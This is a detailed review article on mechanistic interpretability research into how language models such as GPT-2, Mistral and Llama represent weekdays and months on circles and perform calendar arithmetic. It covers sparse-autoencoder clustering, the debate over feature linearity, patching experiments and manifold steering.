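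Seven elements at the corners of a heptagon would form one cluster. Neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, so links connect the whole ring, even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. With a cut-off of 0.7, the heptagon would split into seven single elements. The real weekday cluster also appeared only over a middle range of cut-offs. Low ones merged everything into one cluster, and high ones left each element on its own. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues instead used spectral clustering, set to produce 1,000 clusters.

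Next they run the model's activations through the autoencoder and rebuild each one using only the elements in a single cluster, skipping activations where none of them is active. This removes most of the other information the token represents. They then compute the principal components of the rebuilt activations and plot the first against the second, the second against the third, and so on up to the fifth. They calculate both indices in each of these planes and average them, because finding the best rotation in all dimensions at once would take too much computation.

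The procedure worked on an artificial example. Engels and colleagues placed two circles in orthogonal planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each data point from one circle or the other, and trained an autoencoder with 64 elements. The clusters of elements matched the two planes, and the reconstructed points formed almost exactly the original circles. But this was an easy case, because the circles were exactly orthogonal and never active together, and the researchers had set the number of clusters to two.

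The team did much of its search of the real models by eye, as co-author Eric Michaud described in a comment on *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), an essay by Jake Mendel of Apollo Research. They plotted the 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters whose elements were most similar, and looked at plots of about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters from layer 8 of Mistral. They also tried grouping elements by how often they were active together, but the resulting clusters were less interesting.

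### Circles, cones and ranks

Three notable clusters in GPT-2 each formed a circle, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months in order, and one with the years of the twentieth century. The circle of years is surprising if circles are supposed to reflect repeating cycles, since 1900 does not follow 1999.

In Mistral, only the rings for days and months seemed clearly interesting. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. So at least some points on the rings belong to words other than the names of days and months, though these words have meanings of their own.

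The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. Engels and colleagues call the first component an "intensity" direction, because it reflects how strongly the cluster is active. Suppose a day's activation is t × (1, 0.5 cos θ, 0.5 sin θ), where the day determines the angle θ, and t is 1 for half the tokens and 3 for the others. If all days are equally common, the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.625 along each of the other two. The first principal component therefore measures t, and a plot of the second and third shows each day at two distances from the centre, 0.5 and 1.5. In three dimensions, the points lie on a cone with its tip at the origin.

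Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the whole structure is best thought of as a cone. Part of that shape may come from the sparse autoencoder they used. It adds up non-negative amounts of its dictionary elements, so scaling any sum it can produce up or down gives another sum it can produce.

The researchers ranked the GPT-2 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Out of 1,000 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 tries. But the researchers had picked these three because they looked like rings, and rings score well on both indices, so the ranks mainly show that the indices match visual judgment. The months' rank also depends on the scoring method. Under an alternative that ranked the clusters on each index separately, the days came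 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

Most of the other high-ranking clusters have no obvious interpretation. Engels and colleagues list several reasons they might have found so few interpretable examples: they may have failed to understand some clusters, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many such features. Mendel suspects a streetlight effect, since researchers who knew about circles in networks trained on clock arithmetic were primed to notice more of them. One reader of the essay replied that a circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent such arithmetic, so circles should be common whether or not anyone looks for them.

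### Could seven separate directions produce the same plot?

Suppose a model stores each day as the sum of two vectors, one shared by all the days and one unique to that day, all of them orthogonal. If the shared vector is large enough, the dictionary elements for the days are similar enough to cluster together. The shared vector also gives the cluster an intensity direction. The seven unique vectors vary equally in six dimensions and do not form a circle.

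A plot could still show a circle, because projecting the seven separate points onto some planes in those six dimensions gives an exact regular heptagon. The mixture index is 2/7 in such a plane, although it is 6/7 in the full space. Scores calculated in two dimensions therefore can't rule out seven separate directions.

The order of the days is better evidence. Seven points can sit around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one of these is the order of the week. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders. Mendel also says that the order of the days is surprising, but that their similar directions and common subspace are not.

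However, the order of the days around the ring doesn't show how much of the representation the ring accounts for. If the seven days are represented by vectors of length 1, with inner products of 0.05 between neighbouring days and 0 between all other pairs, the vectors are almost orthogonal. Their first two principal components still show a perfect heptagon with the days in order. That plane accounts for 36% of the variation among the days, compared with 33% for any plane if neighbouring days had no similarity.

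Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a related warning in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) against treating the remaining principal components as noise when the first few show a clean shape. The model may need those remaining components to distinguish neighbouring points. Nearby points on a smooth curve have nearly parallel vectors, and telling Monday from Tuesday may require more separation than a flat circle allows.

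There is some evidence that the weekday ring in GPT-2 involves more than a faint similarity between neighbouring days. Another reader of Mendel's essay looked up the dictionary elements and found that they tend to be active on several days, with different strengths. Elements would behave this way if they were spread around a circle, but not if each stood for a separate day. The reader also noted that the dictionary elements themselves show the order of the days, but much less clearly than the rebuilt activations do.

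### The argument over the word "linear"

The paper first appeared in May 2024 as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Critics of the title argued that a circle in a plane is still linear in the additive sense, so Engels and colleagues had found a two-dimensional feature rather than a nonlinear one.

Olah's note, from July 2024, blamed earlier definitions for some of the confusion. It credited the paper with showing that Anthropic's own writing on the subject, including the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had been unclear. Olah proposed to separate linearity from one-dimensionality and to keep the word "linear" for its mathematical sense, which requires two things:

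- Composition as addition: the model represents several features together by adding up their contributions.
- Intensity as scaling: making a feature stronger multiplies its contribution by a number and leaves its meaning unchanged.

A ring of days can satisfy both. If Monday is (1, 0) in the plane of the ring, then (2, 0) is a stronger Monday, and only a change of angle gives a different day. All the points that represent Monday form a ray from the origin, and the rays for all the days form a cone. Engels and colleagues reported this shape in GPT-2, but the autoencoder is biased toward finding cones, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

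The second condition does exclude some representations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study of recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Some of these networks represented a token's position with concentric layers, like those of an onion. Scaling an activation up would move it to another layer and change the position it represents, so its length can't be treated as intensity.

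Olah considers this mathematical kind of linearity much more important than whether features are one-dimensional. Most interpretability methods can adapt with little change to features that need several dimensions, but if features did not add and scale, the field would have to reconsider basic matters such as how to interpret a network's weights. Olah was not confident that the definition would last, however, and considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can read off a feature's intensity with little error.

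Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. They first kept the title and added a footnote explaining that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. The version published at ICLR 2025 is titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. It divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims and disputes only the first. The first is that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and the second is that the model's state is a sparse sum of these representations. The footnote describes this division as a consensus that came out of the discussion, but Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, still found no agreement on the correct formulation.

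### Which claims the ring refutes

Even the one-dimensional claim is harder to refute than the new title suggests, because we can describe the same ring in several ways. Each day has an angle θ on the ring.

| Description | Features | Where they lie |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | the day, with value (cos θ, sin θ) | a plane |
| Two features | cos θ and sin θ | two orthogonal directions |
| Seven features | "is Monday", "is Tuesday" and so on, each 0 or 1 | the corners of a heptagon |

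All three descriptions give identical activations. In the second, each feature is a single number along its own direction, and a linear function can recover it exactly, so it satisfies both linear representation and linear accessibility as Garg and colleagues define them. Any feature with several dimensions can be redescribed in the same way. A ring can therefore refute the one-dimensional claim only if something restricts what counts as a feature, which the irreducibility requirement is meant to do.

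Describing the day as two features, cos θ and sin θ, is awkward because neither means much on its own. They also depend on each other, since their squares always sum to 1, and any other pair of orthogonal axes in the plane would work equally well. Olah makes a similar point about the rays of a multi-dimensional feature. Each ray has a fixed meaning and works as a one-dimensional feature, so probes and steering vectors can succeed even if the underlying feature has more dimensions. But no ray is special, so listing them as separate features would produce an infinite list.

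A more serious alternative is that the model has seven on-off features, one for each day. Prieto and colleagues point out that a circle can arise from one-dimensional features whose directions are arranged in a circle. This is consistent with the claim that every feature has a direction, but not with the expectation that different features have almost orthogonal directions, because the directions for neighbouring days on a flat ring overlap heavily.

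The simplest superposition account also leaves the order of the days unexplained, because it doesn't determine which directions overlap. Mendel argues that if someone knew every feature in a model and when it was active, but placed the directions at random, the resulting activations would be less useful than the originals. Specifying how strongly each pair of directions overlaps would repair the account, but as another reader of the essay objected, those overlaps determine the whole arrangement apart from an overall rotation, so specifying them assumes most of what needs explaining.

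The ring also conflicts with the idea that every relation between concepts corresponds to adding a fixed vector, as in the step from "king" to "queen". With Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), the step to the next day is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is far from Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). No other arrangement of the days would fix this, because seven steps in the same direction can't lead back to Monday, even if their lengths differ. "The day after" therefore can't have a direction in the way gender does in Park and colleagues' account. However, a rotation by 51 degrees takes each day to the next, and a rotation is a linear map, which a network can carry out by multiplying by a matrix.

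If the day of the week is one feature and the model uses the ring, the strong form of the linear hypothesis is false. The weak form is unaffected, and so is the claim that activations are sums of contributions. The search is not independent evidence for that claim, though, because it used a sparse autoencoder, which assumes that activations are sums.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, who proposed the distinction between strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, explains why it matters in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). One proposed AI safety strategy is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous, but this makes sense only if the list describes the model completely. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary of features could contain nine elements,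 one for each combination, and a researcher reading it would miss that the model represents colour and shape separately. A researcher could similarly miss a circle if the dictionary had a separate element for each day of the week.

The plots can't show whether one feature or seven better describes the week. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single multi-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Mistral.

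Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on how the model uses its activations. For a set of prompts about different days, they would replace the component of one prompt's activation in a given subspace with the corresponding component from another prompt. If the model then gives the second prompt's answer for every pair of prompts, the subspace contains everything that matters for the task. The representation is multi-dimensional if no line has this property but a larger subspace does. They did not use this as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and their search was meant to work without one. However, they acknowledge that the definition they did use is purely statistical, so a feature can be irreducible without the model ever using it.

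## Intervention experiments: does the model do calendar arithmetic with the circle?

Researchers test whether later layers use the circular representation of weekdays by changing an activation while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. Calendar arithmetic, such as "what month is six months after August?", is a natural test because adding on a cycle is equivalent to rotating around a circle. Small networks trained on this kind of addition learn to compute it by rotation.

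### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer model only on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model quickly memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also added the remaining pairs correctly.

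The method that the researchers recovered from its weights is easiest to follow on a circle of twelve. Let each month take up 30 degrees, so that January is at 30°, February at 60° and August at 240°. August then has the coordinates (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.5, −0.87). The number six is half a turn, or 180°, which has the coordinates (−1, 0). To add the two angles, the network uses the identities

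cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60°, so the answer is February. The network never has to subtract twelve, because moving twelve months around the circle returns to the same point. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for February, 0.87 for January and March, and −1 for August.

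The identities multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. If the question were always "six months after", the rotation would be a fixed linear map. When the number of months varies, the network has to multiply two inputs, which a purely linear network can't do. Nanda and colleagues found that the layer's two nonlinear parts, attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), do the multiplication. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's activation separately, and its hidden units are called neurons.

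A single circle separates 113 numbers poorly. If adding 1 turned the point by only 1/113 of a turn, the correct answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The trained network instead used five circles, on which adding 1 turns the point by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the next number about −2. None of the five circles has the numbers in counting order. On the 14/113 circle, for example, neighbouring points are numbers that differ by 8. The algorithm therefore doesn't require the sequential order seen in the circles for days and months.

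The five circles correspond to ten directions in the MLP's output, a cosine and a sine for each. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those ten directions halved the network's error, while removing them made it perform worse than uniform guessing. This network therefore uses the circles to do the arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues named the method the "clock" algorithm and found a different one, the "pizza" algorithm, in some similar networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered and extends the result to multiplication, which the trained network converts into addition using logarithms.

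These networks were trained on a single task and could use all their weights for it. A language model learns many other tasks, including ordinary addition, so it might reach the same answers in another way.

### Replacing the day

Engels and colleagues tested language models with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They combined every starting day with every number of days from one to seven, and every starting month with every number of months from one to twelve. They scored the answers by comparing the models' predictions for only the names of days or months.

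| Model | Days: correct out of 49 | Months: correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear rings for days and months but can't do calendar arithmetic, so a ring alone is not enough. The two larger models can do it, but they fail when the same problems are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

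Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about days, 13 were one day early, and of its 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month early. A rotation that stops slightly short would cause such errors, but so would miscounting by one. Mistral also missed all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day, although a full turn around the circle leads back to the same day. It got 11 of the 12 matching questions about twelve months right. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 errors on days, whatever the question.

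Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use the circle by patching, which replaces part of an activation during a run. They patched the activation at the token that names the day, such as "Monday", in two steps.

In the first step, they reduced the activations from all the prompts to their first five principal components and fitted a linear map, which they call a circular probe, from these five numbers to two. The probe maps Monday as close as possible to (1, 0), Tuesday to (0.62, 0.78) and so on around the circle. Such a probe can find a circle that the model doesn't use, so the evidence that the model uses the circle comes from the second step.

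In the second step, they chose a new day and wrote its position into the activation:

h′ = h̄ + U(c − c̄).

Here h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, c is the chosen point on the circle, c̄ is the point where the probe places the average activation, and U turns a shift in the plane back into a shift of the activation. For example, to replace Monday with Thursday, the researchers set c to (−0.90, 0.43). If the model reads the day from this plane, it should continue "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday". The researchers did not copy any activations from a real Thursday prompt. They also erased everything else specific to the original prompt at that token, since other traces of Monday could have interfered with the new value.

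They ran this for every question and every alternative starting point, which made 294 experiments on days and 1,584 on months for each model. Each time, they compared the logits of the old and new answers, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. They compared the results with three baselines:

- replacing the whole activation with the one from a real prompt about the new day;
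- replacing only the first five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged;
- replacing the whole activation with the average.

In the early layers, setting the angle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. Two numbers were enough to specify the day or month in the question. Further tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle suggested that the model reads the day from the angle.

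Setting the angle usually worked better than replacing all five components, even though the five components contain the plane of the circle. The five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, while the circular patch replaced it with its average. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about circles, but it suggests that the activation holds further traces of the original day outside the five components, and that these traces affect the model's output.

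Changing the activation at "Monday" stopped having an effect at around layers 15 to 17. By then, attention had copied the day to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

### The plane from the sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues fitted the circular probe to the task's own prompts, so its plane might be unrelated to the rings from the earlier search, which used ordinary text. They therefore repeated the experiment on days in Mistral with the plane they had obtained by clustering the dictionary elements of the layer 8 autoencoder. They still used the day labels to fit positions within the plane, but they did not choose the plane to suit the task.

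At layer 8, the logit of the old answer minus that of the new one averaged −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the ordinary circular probe. A difference of −2.01 makes the new answer about 7 times as probable as the old one, and −2.58 about 13 times. The autoencoder's plane carried over better to other layers, though. When the researchers applied both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, while the ordinary probe gave 0.03. The ordinary probe had practically stopped working, probably because it had picked up details specific to layer 8.

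The search found a plane without reference to any task, and writing a different day into that plane changed the model's answers as predicted. This is the best evidence that the rings in the plots are more than a pattern in the data. However, Engels and colleagues had a usable plane for only one layer of Mistral and did not repeat the test in Llama.

### Two ways to get from August to February

Engels and colleagues conclude that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Their patches support the claim that the model reads the month from the circle, but not that it uses the circle to add. Suppose a patch replaces August with October in "six months from August". A model that rotates starts at 300°, adds 180° and reaches 480°, which is the same as 120°, or April. A model that looks up October as the tenth month computes 10 + 6 = 16, subtracts 12 and also answers April.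 The two models would respond identically to all 1,584 patches on months.

To find the later steps, the researchers patched whole components and traced the answer to MLPs at the last token, at around layers 20 to 25. The main principal components there showed no circle. They then used regression to subtract everything that depended on the starting day alone or on the number of days alone. In Mistral at layer 25, the remainder formed a very clear ring, ordered by the answer. They suggest that the late MLPs may be running the clock or the pizza algorithm. However, the ring shows only how the model stores the answer. Names of days lie on a ring when they appear in the question, so a ring in the answer would be unsurprising whatever method the model used to compute it.

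The alternative route requires the model to add ordinary numbers, which also involves circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the activation for a number combines a straight line, along which the number grows, with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix. The circle of period 10 returns to its starting point after every ten numbers, so it encodes the last digit, and the circle of period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even.

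In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation of one number with the fitted helix for another. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new sum by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they replaced the whole activation and 3.1 when they used a fitted polynomial with the same number of terms. Helices fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not raise the logit in this way. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. They regard this as the clock algorithm on number circles.

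*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports similar circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the models that Engels and colleagues patched, with a separate circle for each decimal digit. Shifting a digit by five along its circle often changed the number accordingly. A language model that reads "six months after August" therefore has available both a circle with twelve positions for the months and circles with periods suited to decimal numbers.

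### Where the sum appears

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked which set Llama-3.1-8B uses. They gave it questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?", along with plain sums such as "6+8=". The numbers in the calendar questions went up to two full cycles, as in "twenty-four months after".

To locate the computation, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to patch. To find the part that holds the starting month, for example, training adjusts a small subspace until copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" makes the model answer "December", which is two months after October. The researchers then test the subspace on pairs of prompts held out from training.

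At the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP, the researchers could swap the starting point or the number of steps without changing the other. On the calendar tasks, this worked for 93% to 99% of test pairs. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but they could swap the answer instead. The same change occurred there for plain sums, even though the researchers had trained the subspaces for each task separately. The layer 18 MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

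Using the circular probe of Engels and colleagues, they also found the ring at the token that names the day or month in layer after layer, but they couldn't reliably find the ring for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. If the model rotated a point on the month ring at layer 18, the ring should be present there. But the probe could have missed it, which weakens this evidence against rotation. The probe uses only the first five principal components, and in Mistral the ring for the answer didn't appear in the main components until Engels and colleagues had subtracted the effects of the inputs.

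### Three, fifteen and March

A patching test between calendar questions and plain sums settles the matter more directly. Two months after January is March, and so is seven months after August. On a circle of twelve, the two questions end at the same point:

- 30° + 60° = 90°
- 240° + 210° = 450°, which is the same as 90°.

Two months after January and seven months after August are both March, but the ordinary sums differ, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 8 + 7 = 15. If layer 18 held only a position on the month ring, its activation would not distinguish the two questions, so moving it into an unrelated sum would produce the same output both times.

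Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant part of the layer 18 activation from month questions into prompts of the form "a+b=". Patches from questions with a sum of 3 made the model output 3, and those from questions with a sum of 15 made it output 15. Over all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, and it never gave a month. This figure counts answers that were 100 too high as successes. For example, the patch for "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and in some cases the larger number was more probable. The researchers suggest that calendar sums are too small for the model to need a hundreds digit, so the patch doesn't specify one.

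The patch is unlikely to have carried the two inputs, 8 and 7, for the addition prompt to add. The researchers patched the output of layer 18, after the MLP that combines the inputs, and at that point they could no longer cleanly swap the inputs. The successful transfer between tasks is also more convincing than the high scores within each task, because the researchers had not trained the subspaces to make such transfers work.

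The reverse transfer also worked. Patching the result of "6+8=" into any month question made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers month questions correctly without a patch. For all three calendar tasks, the transfer produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

The patches also showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", patching into a sum still revealed the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, here June.

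### Fourteen on several circles

Feucht and colleagues then examined how layer 18 represents the sum. They trained probes on plain sums to look for circles of every period up to 150 and found those with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The probes also found the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in calendar questions. The probes' training data contained no days or months, so the probes could not have learned the pattern from calendar labels.

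Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of the researchers are based, explains 6 + 8 one circle at a time in its account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model does a small addition on each circle and gets a remainder. The table adds the circle of period 20 to Goodfire's example.

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
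| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The first three rows would be the same if the sum were 4, and the answer would then be April. Only a longer period, such as 20, separates 4 from 14. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers, which lie close together on a circle with a long period. For example, 13 and 14 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

So the model adds using circles that represent numbers, much as the clock algorithm would, and does not use the circle of months in this step.

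Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Each responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. By the same criterion, 16 of the 28 matter for months and 15 for weekdays. The table gives the model's accuracy when they switched off these neurons, and when they switched off all the others in that MLP instead. The calendar questions here cover a single cycle.

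| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to all four tasks. Without them, the model still answers calendar questions correctly far more often than chance, so it must have other ways of getting some right. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as we would expect if the circle of period 2 distinguishes adjacent numbers.

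Feucht and colleagues also changed the sum represented on the number circles. For "four months after March", the sum is 4 + 3 = 7 and the answer is July, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer to June. This worked on average, but only when they multiplied the circles' contribution by ten, and it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January". An intervention that strong can push a model into states it never reaches on its own. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The transfers between calendar questions and plain sums are better evidence because they used activations at their natural size.

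### Why weekdays are less clear than months

The weekday results are messier. When the researchers moved weekday questions into plain sums, the outputs followed the expected pattern but were too high by 4, as if Monday were day 5. When they wrote new sums onto the circles, the numbering that worked best had Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation for either result, but suspect that the model never learned a consistent numbering because weekdays, unlike months, don't have a standard one.

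For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues wrote only to the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, because the longer periods hardly overlapped with the part of the activation that mattered. But these three circles can't distinguish sums that differ by ten. Counting from Monday as 1, a sum of 4 means Thursday and a sum of 14 means Sunday, and changing the starting number doesn't remove the problem. The model gets 92% of these questions right, so something else must carry the missing information. The researchers think they probably missed some neurons with longer periods.

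Switching off the 28 neurons more than halved the model's accuracy, so the claim that they matter for weekdays is better supported than the claim that Llama turns Friday into a number and adds three to it. The evidence for this kind of addition is much stronger for months, such as adding three months to August.

### How the two studies fit together

The experiments intervened at different points in the computation, so their results are compatible.

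| | Engels and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Token | the one that names the day or month | the last one before the answer |
| Layers | early layers, before about 15 to 17 | layer 18 |
| What they replaced | the position on a ring of 7 or 12 | the part of the activation that holds the sum |
| What it shows | the model reads the day or month from the ring | the model adds ordinary numbers |

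Together, they suggest the following sequence for "six months after August" in Llama-3.1-8B. The token "August" has a position on the month ring. By layer 18, attention has brought both the month and the number six to the last token. The MLP there treats August as 8 and produces 14 on the number circles. Later layers turn 14 into February, and a ring of months becomes visible again at layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues intervened at the start of this sequence, where changing the month's angle on the ring changes which number enters the sum.

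Whether the model rotates the ring or looks up a number from it doesn't matter for the strong form of the linear hypothesis, because the model uses the ring either way. Patching shows that position in the plane affects the answer, but not whether the model treats the plane as one continuous feature or as a place to store seven separate labels.

The combined sequence assumes that closely related models work alike, and there are reasons to doubt this. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum went past December. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a first month and a last one, since on a circle, four months after November is no harder than four months after January. Part of the drop comes from the larger numbers in those questions, but a gap remains when the questions add at most twelve months. The model's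 accuracy on that set was 82%, which implies that it answered only about two thirds of the questions that pass December correctly. Llama 3 8B, on the same combinations of month and number, got 77 of 78 such questions right. However, its prompts were worded differently, and Engels and colleagues considered only month names as possible answers. The difficulty with passing December may therefore depend on the model or the prompt, so it is weak evidence about the method of addition.

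Neither study ran the March test on Mistral. Mistral has decimal circles, so it could use the same route, but so far its ring for the answer fits rotation equally well. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models use the mechanism they found. They tested only questions that count forwards, so the model might handle questions like "four months before July" differently.

The step from 14 to February remains unexplained even in Llama-3.1-8B, since Feucht and colleagues did not study it. The model could still use a ring of twelve months for this step. At 30 degrees per month, 14 comes to 420°, the same point as 60°, which is February, so placing the sum on the ring would remove the extra twelve without a separate subtraction.

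## Intervention experiments: a continuous ring or seven separate states?

A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, so researchers could have drawn the circle in the plots without the model using it. The ring is a single continuous feature if positions between the days also have a meaning, for example if a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents midnight or "one of the two". Otherwise, the model has seven separate states that lie in a circle. The patches that changed the starting day of a sum are consistent with both possibilities, because they used only the positions of the seven days.

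In this research, a manifold is a curve or curved surface on which a concept's values appear to lie. Much recent work on steering relies on the idea that every point on the manifold stands for a meaningful value. *Spokes, not a Ring* named this idea the "continuous manifold assumption".

### Very early and very late on Monday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots formed clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with no points between neighbouring days. Their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought intermediate points would make the ring look more like a representation of time. They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane formed by the day names alone. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer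 to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

This result shows that words about time can move a day's activation in the expected direction, but the researchers only plotted the activations and didn't test whether the model uses the movement.

Researchers wrote positions between the days into Mistral when they tested points inside and outside the circle on calendar arithmetic, but they recorded only the highest-scoring day as the answer. Some day has to score highest at every point, so the plane would divide into sectors whether the model used a continuous ring or seven separate states.

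### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made a more detailed case for following the curve. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them for each correct answer. They then drew a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) through the seven averages.

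A second curve runs through the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for all other words combined. The average outputs for the seven answers also form a loop in calendar order, because the model gives much of its leftover probability to the days next to the answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues first compared distances on the two curves. The table gives the correlations with distance along the output curve.

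| Distance between activations | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted curve | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| In a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence for continuity than they appear to be. Only the averages come from the model. The researchers interpolated the points between them on both curves, four for each pair of weekdays and one for each pair of months. Between these averages, the test therefore compares one fitted curve with another. Any two rings with the same order and roughly equal spacing would have a correlation close to 1.

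The low correlations for straight lines are more surprising, because on an exact flat circle the straight-line distance between two points correlates at about 0.98 with the distance around the circle. The much lower figure for months suggests that their curve bends far out of any single plane.

The researchers then steered the model by moving the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. They did this for each pair of days and recorded the output at each step. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words together became more probable than any single day.

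They also measured how far the outputs deviated from the curve of natural outputs. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 when they steered along the fitted curve and 0.93 when they steered in a straight line. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. However, steering along the curve also kept the prompt's activation outside the 64 components, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a blend of two averages. That replacement may have caused some of the unnatural outputs.

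The jumps at layer 28 also suggest that much of what separates the days there lies outside the plane of the circle. Suppose the days lie on a flat circle of radius 1 and the last layers score each day by an inner product with its direction. Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, Wednesday and Thursday would each score 0.20, and Tuesday and Friday only 0.05, so even a straight path would pass through the days in order. If each day had its own orthogonal direction, Tuesday and Friday would each score 0.5 at the midpoint and the other days 0, so the output would jump from Tuesday to Friday.

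In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search began from a straight line, but the path it found bent towards the fitted curve. For weekdays, this path scored 0.77 and a straight line scored 0.42, on a scale where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the fitted curve. This is better evidence that the fitted curve is a good route, because the search didn't use it. But any path that produces "Wednesday" on the way from Tuesday to Thursday has to pass near the activations that normally produce "Wednesday", even if the weekdays are seven separate states.

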